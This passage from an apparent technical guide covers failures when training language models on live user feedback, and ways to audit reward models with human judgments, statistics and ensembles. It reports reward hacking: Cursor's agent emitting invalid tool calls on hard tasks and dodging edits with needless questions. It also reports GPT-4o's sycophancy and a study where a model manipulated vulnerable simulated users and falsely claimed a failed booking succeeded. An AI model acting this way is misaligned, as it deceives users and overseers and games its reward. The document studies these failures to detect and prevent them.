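| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
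| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The fall in depth was small, with a margin of error from −5.6% to −0.2%. Version 12 counted as a failure because the reward model had predicted the biggest improvement so far and users showed none. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy toward responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

Their second reward model, which takes both responses as input together instead of scoring each separately, also preferred version 12 on user traffic, 66.8% of the time. Of the three figures, only the internal one went against version 12. Their account doesn't make clear whether the user and internal figures came from the same reward model or from separate models, each trained on its own kind of traffic. A team copying the check would need to know, because the gap could come from different prompts or different reward models.

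The evidence for the jump in emoji use mentioned earlier is inconsistent. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp increase in versions 11 and 12, but their detailed results show emojis in 15.9% and 16.7% of those versions' responses, down from 20.2% in version 10. They also don't say how version 12's training differed from version 11's, so it's hard to know which behaviours the reward model had overrated.

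After this failure, the team began treating a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. It also decided to keep the reward model win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%, because a higher rate probably means the policy has moved beyond what the reward model can score reliably.

The team's results give this limit only weak support. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic and were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 respected the limit, although version 14 reached 68.1%. They may have been using the second reward model, which gave version 14 a win rate of 64.0%. Elsewhere they mention keeping win rates below 70%, which would have ruled out only version 12, but it is easy to find a limit that excludes a single failure after it has happened.

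The gap between the two kinds of traffic distinguishes version 12 more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12 and about 11 for version 14, the next largest. This pattern, too, is based on only one failure.

A win-rate limit also restricts the change in each release, but not the total change across releases. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. If those odds multiplied with each release, the policy after eight releases would beat the original in 96% of comparisons, even though no single release had exceeded the limit.

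### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions at Cursor

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, changes much faster than Meta's characters. In each five-hour cycle, Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version. They convert users' responses into rewards, update the model, and test it before releasing it.

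In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the method kept the agent's edits in users' code 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and made responses 10.3% faster. But the policy's behavior also exposed two flaws in how Cursor calculated rewards.

One problem involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, as many teams would. Cursor's model, Composer, then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

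Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, valid attempts average −0.6, while broken calls are left out of training and so score 0. Failed attempts make valid calls less likely, so broken calls become a growing share of the total even though they are never rewarded. On a task with a 90% success rate, valid attempts average +0.8, so a broken call scores worse than a typical valid attempt. Broken calls would therefore be most common on the hardest tasks, where an engineer could easily mistake them for ordinary errors. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting broken calls as failures.

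The other flaw discouraged Composer from editing code. Part of the reward depended on its changes to the user's code, so it could avoid any penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Some of these questions were useful, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. With the rewards above, asking would score higher than editing only when an edit had less than a 50% chance of success, so Composer would still make edits that were more likely to succeed than fail. Jackson and colleagues say that in their reward function the incentive never reversed, because of a quirk they don't describe. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply, but they saw the decline while monitoring the product and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

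The heart reward at Meta had the opposite effect and halved the number of follow-up questions. A team can't tell whether more or fewer questions is progress without checking whether the questions were needed.

The episode also weakens Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users expose reward hacking. Their monitoring caught the unnecessary questions, and they don't mention complaints. A user who gets a needless question may just answer it, and then the training data shows no annoyance. They also don't say who noticed the broken tool calls or how common the calls had become.

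Developers need to watch for odd habits just as much when training involves no users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, where the model started writing long reasoning in code comments and at one point used no tool except the terminal. The team adds rewards that discourage such habits as it finds them. It also stopped dividing each group's advantages by their standard deviation, a step in GRPO that can turn trivial differences into large updates.

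### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Users quickly complained that the updated model flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", which ChatGPT said had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

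The behaviour is called *sycophancy*, which means pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI, the model went beyond flattery and also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

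A small example shows how testing changes separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1.0 point above a flattering one, and a thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the candid one. Adding the thumbs reward at half weight still leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.25. Suppose another change shrinks the main reward's lead from 1.0 to 0.7. By itself, that change also leaves the candid answer ahead. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.05. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or the size of each change's effect, and it calls its diagnosis an early assessment.

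OpenAI had tested the combined update before release. The update generally did well in offline tests, and users seemed to like it in the A/B test, but none of the offline tests measured sycophancy. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had put several candidates through A/B tests. The version it chose, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return each day.

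A company that always releases the candidate model users like best adds selection pressure, much like picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses. If users tend to prefer flattery, the company's models will drift toward it even if training includes no reward based on thumbs ratings.

The warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model, but the two accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the update because its metrics were good.

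The disagreement affects what other companies should learn. If nobody identified the problem, OpenAI mainly lacked a test for it. If a team identified it but was overruled, OpenAI also lacked a rule requiring launch decisions to take such warnings into account. OpenAI later promised to address both gaps by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

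Another proposed fix is less convincing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But people in the A/B test returned to HH more often, so return visits, an obvious way to measure lasting satisfaction, favoured the sycophantic model. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This makes usage a poor measure of whether people are better off, although it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm.

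Rolling back didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though they don't trace these to a particular update.

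In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company had corrected the model's training, but it still had a commercial reason to prefer whichever version people returned to most.

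### How far the errors compounded

In most of these failures, a policy exploited a flawed reward within one update. The heart experiment had a single round of training. Version 12 went wrong in one release, and version 13 recovered.

GPT-4o is harder to classify because one sycophantic version followed another. Users' thumbs-up reactions to flattery from the first version could have helped train the second, but OpenAI hasn't said whether they did. Alternatively, the second version may have inherited a sycophantic tendency from the first, which the new reward then strengthened.

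Cursor's loop ran for many rounds, and the falling share of edits shows that the error's effects accumulated. The flaw in the reward stayed the same, and each update pushed the policy further in the same direction. This also happened with the frozen reward model in the ten-round illustration, where a habit grew from 1% of responses to 60%. At five hours a round, ten rounds would take about two days. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many rounds passed before they stepped in.

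A stronger example of compounding comes from outside live-chat scoring. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit across several generations of models. The reward OpenAI created for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

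The habit spread to responses written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data it used to train GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which rewarded responses contain the habit, some are used as examples to imitate in later training, and the next model produces the habit more readily.

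GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. Carry-over through the training data could explain the increase. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have contributed directly, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects. It addressed both by removing the reward and filtering creature words from the training data.

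The published cases probably underrepresent slow compounding. Companies can only describe failures they have noticed, and they notice a sudden change more easily than one that grows a little with each release. OpenAI first measured the goblins in November 2025 and didn't retire the Nerdy personality until the following March, even though the habit was conspicuous and easy to search for. A gradual rise in agreeableness would be much harder to find.

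### Signs of trouble

The signs in these cases are reasons to investigate. Each can also have a harmless cause, so a team that reversed every update showing one of them would discard some good updates.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase becomes several times more common | "Bye" at Meta AI; goblins at OpenAI | Users are raising different topics |
| One reward rises while another falls | Hearts and helpfulness at Meta AI | The team accepted a small trade-off |
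| The reward model win rate is unusually high | Version 12 of Meta's characters | The new version is much better, as versions 11 and 14 seem to have been |
| Win rates diverge between kinds of traffic | Version 12 of Meta's characters | Users and internal testers want different things |
| Invalid outputs increase on hard tasks | Broken tool calls at Cursor | A tool has a software fault |
| A routine action becomes rarer | Edits at Cursor; follow-up questions at Meta AI | The action was often unnecessary |
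| Experienced testers object although the metrics are good | GPT-4o at OpenAI | The testers' tastes differ from users' |

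## Checking the reward model against human judgment

People notice these warning signs only if they look at the right number or read the right responses. A regular audit depends less on luck. People judge a sample of recent conversations without seeing the reward model's scores, and the company then compares their judgments with those scores.

### Setting up the audit

Policy training relies on the reward model to rank responses to the same prompt. To test these rankings, the company draws recent prompts at random, has the current policy write two responses to each, and asks people which is better. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gave the higher score to the response people chose. To learn how often the product gives acceptable answers, the company instead asks people to grade the responses users received as pass or fail.

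The procedure is the same in both cases:

1. Draw the sample at random from the current round's traffic.
2. Set it aside before selecting any training data. Never use it to train the policy or the reward model, or to choose between candidate versions of either.
3. Shuffle the order of the responses, and hide the scores and version names from the judges.
4. Compare the judgments with the scores only after all the judgments are in.
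5. Draw a new sample for the next round.

A team can easily break the rule against choosing between candidates. Suppose it tests 16 equally accurate reward models on the same 400 pairs and keeps the best. If the models' errors were unrelated, the chosen model's measured accuracy would be about 4 points above its true accuracy, purely from selection. Real candidates tend to fail on the same pairs, which shrinks this effect but doesn't remove it. A team that wants to compare candidates needs a separate set of pairs.

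A new sample is necessary because the old one contains responses from the previous policy. Meta's September reward model would have kept passing an audit built from September's comparisons, even though its accuracy on October's comparisons was 57%.

Nie and colleagues follow several of these rules. They keep evaluation conversations separate from training conversations. When annotators compare two versions over a whole chat, the chat continues from a randomly chosen response, so neither version gains an advantage by writing more of the history. But their evaluation prompts come from the same selection process as their training prompts, which sets limits on each character and a minimum share of opening turns. A win rate on that mixture doesn't describe Meta's actual traffic unless the team reweights the results.

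### How many judgments an audit needs

If people judge n pairs and the reward model's accuracy is a, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 72%, this comes to about 4.4 percentage points.

The same arithmetic shows how large a decline the audit can detect. Suppose the reward model has long been right 72% of the time, and the team investigates whenever an audit finds accuracy below 67.6%, the bottom of that range. An audit of 400 pairs will then detect a fall to 65% about 86% of the time, but will usually miss a fall to 69%.

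| Pairs judged | Margin of error at 72% | Chance of catching a fall to 65% | Chance of catching a fall to 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 points | 35% | 10% |
| 400 | 4.4 points | 86% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | Over 99% | 56% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 points | Over 99% | 84% |

Detecting a collapse like that of Meta's September model takes far fewer judgments. Even with only 100 pairs, a team would detect a fall from 72.5% to 57% about nine times in ten. Slow drift is harder to detect. A team worried about it can pool several rounds of audits, but would then notice the drift later.

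These figures assume that the team knows the normal accuracy well. If the 72% came from one earlier audit of 400 pairs, both numbers are uncertain, and the chance of detecting the fall to 65% drops to a little under 60%. The early audits should therefore be larger.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With this threshold, a reward model that hasn't changed still fails 2.5% of audits. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, 20 rounds take about four days.

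### Correcting an estimate for all traffic

An audit covers a few hundred exchanges, while the reward model can score all traffic. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the audit to measure the reward model's bias, then subtracts that bias from the model's result on all traffic.

Suppose the reward model passes 80% of 200,000 exchanges. People judge 500 other exchanges drawn at random from the same traffic. In 12% of those, the reward model passes a response that people fail, and in 3% it fails a response that people pass. Its pass rate is therefore 12 − 3 = 9 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 71%.

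Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate, from which the margin of error follows:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n).

Here p is the reward model's pass rate on the N unaudited exchanges, n is the number of audited ones, d is the share on which people and the reward model disagree, and b is the bias. With p = 0.80, N = 200,000, n = 500, d = 0.15 and b = 0.09, the margin is 3.3 points. Nearly all of the margin comes from the audit, so scoring two million exchanges instead of 200,000 would make no practical difference.

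The 500 human judgments alone would have given a margin of 4.0 points. Getting the margin down to 3.3 points without the reward model would take about 720 judgments, about 220 more than with it.

An inaccurate reward model can make the estimate worse. If it disagreed with people on 30% of exchanges, with the same 9-point bias, the margin would be 4.7 points, wider than if the company had ignored the scores. A tuned version of the method avoids this by deciding how much weight to give them:

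estimate = people's pass rate in the audit + λ × (reward model's pass rate on other traffic − its pass rate in the audit).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human judgments. In the original example, the best value is about 0.7, which narrows the margin from 3.3 to 3.1 points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues tested these methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with two language models as judges. They treated a random tenth of the votes as the audit, which left 40 to 50 judgments for each pair of models, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. For some combinations of judge and models, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The tuned method's intervals contained it about 90% of the time, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, no narrower than the audited votes alone would give. The correction removed the judges' bias, but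 the judges were too inaccurate to add much information.

The method depends on choosing the 500 audited exchanges at random. If they came from user complaints, the audit would measure the reward model's bias on those exchanges rather than on live conversations in general. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier judgments don't influence which items people judge next, though newer extensions relax this assumption.

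### Why last round's correction may not fit

Human judgments cost money, so a company might measure the reward model's bias once and keep subtracting it. Suppose the reward model passes 90% of exchanges in the next round. Subtracting the old bias of 9 points gives 81%, an apparent improvement of 10 points. But the policy has since trained on the reward model's scores, so the bias may have changed. A new audit might find that the reward model passes but people fail 25% of all exchanges, and that the reverse is true of 2%. The true pass rate would then be 67%, a fall of 4 points.

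Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded a tie. The judge was much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the difference. Using the tuned method with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

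Fiedler summarises a judge's accuracy as J, the share of good responses it passes plus the share of bad ones it fails, minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that passes responses at random has 0. The reward model in the 71% example passes 96% of good responses and fails 59% of bad ones, so its J is about 0.54. Fiedler advises reporting J for each model and the difference between them before reusing any correction. A large difference is a reason not to reuse the correction, but a small one doesn't prove that reuse is safe. On maths questions the difference was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction turned a near-tie into a clear loss for Gemma.

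Each policy update produces a new model, so the company needs fresh human judgments every round of training, even if the reward model hasn't changed.

Repeated audits need protection against false alarms. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use prediction-powered inference to estimate a deployed model's average failure rate since launch. They raise an alarm only when the lower bound on that rate exceeds the upper bound on the original rate plus a chosen tolerance. They set the bounds wide enough to limit the total chance of a false alarm, however many times the team checks.

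In one test, a question-answering model received harder questions from step 200 onward, with one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones per step. The average failure rate crossed the limit at step 280. The method that also used the unlabelled questions raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using labelled questions alone. With the strongest labelling model tested, the alarm came at about step 450. Both methods are slow partly because good early results lower the average. A company could restart the average with every release, but the cap on false alarms would then apply to each release separately.

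### Harm that an average hides

Suppose a policy behaves badly with 2% of users and well with everyone else. A random audit of 400 exchanges would include about eight from that group. Even if the human reviewers failed all eight, the overall pass rate would fall by only two points, which is within the margin of error.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce this pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded encouragement.

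When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage the harmful behaviour, while advising everyone else properly. The details described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without that hint. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the targeting.

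In the therapy setting, the harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the first model began talking users out of booking.

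The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations that made exploitation likely, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. It also trained on ratings directly, without a learned reward model. Adding one wouldn't necessarily help, since a reward model that sees the conversation can learn which users rate encouragement highly. Paid annotators are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. This protection is weaker when annotators chat with the model themselves, as some of Meta's do.

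Later simulations found related problems. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, retrained an assistant on its own conversations with simulated users and found that it became less honest when 10% of those users were biased. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs, regardless of the method, substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took the method into account improved both the model's conduct and its persuasiveness.

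The best evidence from a real product comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the risk that the assistant would distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. An audit could easily miss such cases, since a random sample of 400 conversations would have at most one chance in three of including even one. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. The study doesn't show that training caused these conversations or that Claude singled out particular users.

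### Looking where faults are likely

A random sample has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem if its size is about three divided by the problem's frequency. For a problem that affects one conversation in a thousand, that is about 3,000 conversations. Targeted review requires reading fewer conversations because it selects those more likely to contain faults. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious responses from the training conversations, which contain the cues that trigger the problem.

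The highest-scored responses are a good place to start checking, because the reward model's overestimates concentrate there and training will make similar responses more common. Reviewers should look for responses that score far above the alternatives for the same prompt, since a list of the highest scores overall would mostly contain responses on topics with high baseline scores.

New topics deserve attention because the reward model wasn't trained on human judgments about them. Meta removes near-duplicate prompts by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The same comparison can identify prompts unlike any in the reward model's training data. Another method is to look for responses on which several reward models disagree.

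Small groups of users can suffer from errors that barely affect the average. Meta's characters sometimes replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the reward model was biased toward English replies to Hindi prompts. Nie and colleagues collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and trained the policy on examples from live failures. On a test set of hard cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

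Sudden changes in style are the easiest to search for automatically. Nie and colleagues define simple features, such as the number of emojis or the presence of "I feel like", and measure how often each one appears in preferred and rejected responses. The reward model may learn to overrate features that are much more common in preferred responses. They also measure these features in the policy's responses after each stage of training, which helps locate the stage that caused a change.

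Targeted review can't show how common a fault is. The 75% failure rate in Hindi comes from a set of hard cases, and the rate among all Hindi speakers could have been far lower. Trends are equally unreliable when the selection can change. Sharma and colleagues found that among conversations with user feedback, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they caution that the people leaving feedback may have changed over that period.

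A company can combine both kinds of review if it knows each exchange's chance of selection. Suppose it flags 2,000 of 200,000 exchanges for their unusually high scores, and reviews one in ten of those and one in a thousand of the rest:

| | Exchanges | Reviewed | Failed by people | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All others | 198,000 | 198 | 50 | 50,000 |
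| Total | 200,000 | 398 | 150 | 51,000 |

People failed 38% of the exchanges they reviewed, but the estimated rate for all traffic is 51,000 out of 200,000, or 25.5%. This estimate is valid only if the company samples exchanges at random within each group and leaves no group out. A reviewer who picks whatever looks interesting may find more faults, but nobody can calculate the right weights afterwards.

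Examples from targeted review can go into the reward model's training data to fix the faults they reveal. The random audit has to stay out of training, or it can no longer be used to check whether the fix worked on other conversations.

### What the judges miss

A single person's choice is a noisy measure of what most people would prefer. Suppose that 80% of the time, each judge picks the response most people would prefer. Even a perfect reward model would then agree with the judges on only 80% of pairs. If the model's errors are unrelated to the judges' errors, 72% agreement in an audit means that the model matches the majority about 87% of the time, and 65% agreement means 75%. A 7-point drop in the audit would therefore reflect a drop of about 12 points in how often the model matches the majority.

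In Meta's test of one annotator against three, described earlier, the trained reward model's best improvement was 1.2 points on pairs labelled by one person and 4.1 points on pairs where all three agreed. Detecting the smaller improvement takes about 12 times as many pairs, so paying three people per pair can be worthwhile. Unanimous pairs helped less with Meta's other reward model, which reads both responses together. Trained on the full set of individual labels, it improved by 2.4 points on single labels and 5.0 on unanimous ones, so detecting the smaller improvement takes only about four times as many pairs. Each unanimous pair takes more than three labels on average, because the team has to discard pairs on which people disagree, so triple labelling may not have saved anything in that case.

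Pairs on which all the human judges agree are also easier for a reward model, even one that hasn't trained on such comparisons. Accuracy on these pairs is useful for comparing reward models, but it overstates accuracy on live traffic. A practical compromise is to have one person judge every audited pair and two more judge a random subset to measure how often people agree.

Adding judges doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes chose the riskier response. If reviewers enjoy flattery as much as users do, they will agree with a reward model that overrates it, and the audit won't reveal the error. Prediction-powered inference can't fix this, because it corrects the estimate toward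 the reviewers' judgments.

Asking annotators more specific questions can help. Nie and colleagues ask which response is more engaging, but also whether a response refuses a harmless request or repeats a stock pattern. A company concerned about flattery could ask whether the user's work justifies the praise. Reviewers also need facts that users lack. For example, they need the tool's log to catch a false claim that a booking succeeded. Their concerns must also be able to affect the release, unlike those of the testers who found GPT-4o's behaviour slightly off.

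### Building review into live work

Human judgments are easier to collect in customer support than in general chat, because support employees already read the conversations and know the company's rules. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 support agents judged an AI system's suggestions while helping customers. The agents compared two suggested replies shown in random order, said whether they would use one and why, rated the documents the system had retrieved, and noted any missing information. They judged more than 5,000 cases in total. Each agent judged about 11 a day, so the team produced about 440 a day, slightly more than the 400-pair audit needs.

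Airbnb's previous process had people label logged and simulated conversations offline, and updating the models took three months. The pilot cut this to weeks. To assess the annotations, human and AI reviewers who couldn't see the agents' labels checked them against what the agents had told customers. They might find, for example, that an agent had called a policy document irrelevant and then relied on it. Agreement was higher than in the offline process for all three kinds of label that the team compared:

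| Label | Offline | During live work |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 63.5% | 83.2% |
| Whether to use a reply | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Relevance of documents | 43.6% | 92.3% |

Models trained on the live annotations also scored higher on helpfulness than those trained on the offline ones (0.713 against 0.691). Agents used the new system's suggestions 4.5% more often than the old system's.

It isn't clear how much of this came from judging cases during live work, since the pilot also introduced a new annotation tool. In a second experiment with about 2,000 cases, all agents used the new tool, but some annotated before replying to the customer and others afterwards. Timing made a significant difference only for missing information, where agreement was 76.5% for immediate annotation and 63.9% for delayed. Agreement on the preferred reply was about 67% either way, much closer to the old offline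 figure than to the pilot's 83.2%. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the gap. They recommend that agents record missing information immediately and answer the other questions after they reply.

A company could adapt this process for audits with two changes. The pilot's annotations went into training, so an audit would need to keep a random share of annotations out of training. Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to remove doubtful annotations, which cut 34.5% of the examples for training the reply-writing model. This filter may be reasonable for training data, but it would have to change for an audit because it could discard the judgments that reveal the reward model's errors.

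Agents who annotated stayed about as productive as colleagues who didn't, but the pilot was short, and Zhao and colleagues warn that agents could tire of the extra work. They suggest making annotation optional and correcting for the cases agents choose to skip. The correction would use the same kind of weighting as the flagged-exchange example, except that the company would have to estimate each case's chance of being annotated. If agents skip difficult cases for reasons that the records don't show, the weights will be wrong.

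### When a strong correlation stops holding

Live reactions may cost less to collect than human audits, but the evidence that they can replace audits is limited. Across ten versions of the assistant, P[Love]'s scores had a correlation of 0.95 with live changes in hearts. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta can use the score to decide whether to release any new model, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety. With only ten versions, the correlation is uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The larger problem is that Meta hadn't trained any of the ten to raise this score, so the correlation may not hold for a model trained to do so.

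A correlation across versions reveals only errors that affect some versions more than others. Suppose P[Love] overrates farewells, and all ten versions say goodbye equally often. The error adds the same amount to every average score, so the correlation stays at 0.95. Once a policy trains on P[Love], it learns to say goodbye more often. The error now raises that policy's score more than the others, and how much of the increase is false can't be estimated from the ten earlier versions.

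In Meta's experiment, the forecast was fairly accurate after one round of training, but further training could make it less accurate. Hearts are also an incomplete measure of quality, so even a perfect forecast of them would have supported releasing the policy that ended conversations for no reason.

A release test based on P[Love] is especially weak for a policy trained on P[Love], because training has already raised the score that the test checks. To find out whether the correlation still holds, the company would have to live-test each of several versions trained on the score, at different strengths and over different numbers of rounds. A blind audit of the new policy's responses costs less and can reveal problems that hearts don't measure.

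## Using several reward models to expose errors

A human audit covers only a few hundred exchanges per round. To check every response, a company can train several reward models and compare their scores on the same responses. The group is called an *ensemble*, and each model is a *member*. The company can combine the members' scores into one reward to train the policy, or look for responses on which the scores diverge. Both uses depend on the members making different mistakes.

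### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. The simplest uses the mean of the members' scores. A more cautious rule uses the lowest score, so a response does well only if every member rates it highly. The remaining rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − w × variance.

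Here the variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and w sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score three answers to the question about why bread came out flat. One model badly overrates an answer that lists fifteen causes. All five overrate an answer that confidently but wrongly blames the oven, because they learned from annotators who liked confident answers.

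| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalty, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists five causes | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Lists fifteen causes | 5.0, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.6 | 2.40 | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| Wrongly blames the oven | 2.6, 2.5, 2.7, 2.6, 2.6 | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

The list of fifteen causes ranks above the list of five under the mean because one member gave it 5.0, but the list of five scores higher under the minimum and the penalty. The wrong answer about the oven wins under every rule because its scores are high and close together, so using the minimum or the penalty barely lowers its overall score.

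The penalty gives the fifteen-cause list 1.54, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

reward = −t × ln(average of exp(−score/t)).

A very large t gives the mean, and a t close to zero gives the minimum. The result can never fall below the lowest score. If the uncertainty about a score follows a normal distribution, the formula becomes the penalty rule with w = 1/(2t). With t = 1, the full formula gives the fifteen-cause list 1.95 and the five-cause list 1.99. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the rest of the distribution from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a standard error of about 71% of the true value.

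They also suggest setting t equal to the KL multiplier, which would leave no extra number to tune. That can make the penalty far stronger than the settings that have worked in experiments. Coste and colleagues used a KL multiplier of 0.01, which would imply a w of 50, but they report using values of 0.1 and 0.5.

Members also need a common baseline, because each reward model has its own baseline for every prompt. If one member scored every bread response three points lower than the others did, the mean would rank the responses as it would without that shift, but the minimum would mostly follow that member's ranking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred near zero. A team that scores several responses per prompt can instead subtract each member's average for that prompt from its scores.

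### Two early experiments

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models that differed only in their *fine-tuning seed*, the random number that sets the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the training examples. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The main tests used five ensemble members with 44 million parameters each. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

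When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the final gold reward was up to 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With the reversed labels, the gain reached about 75%. Using the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but using the minimum or the penalty did not.

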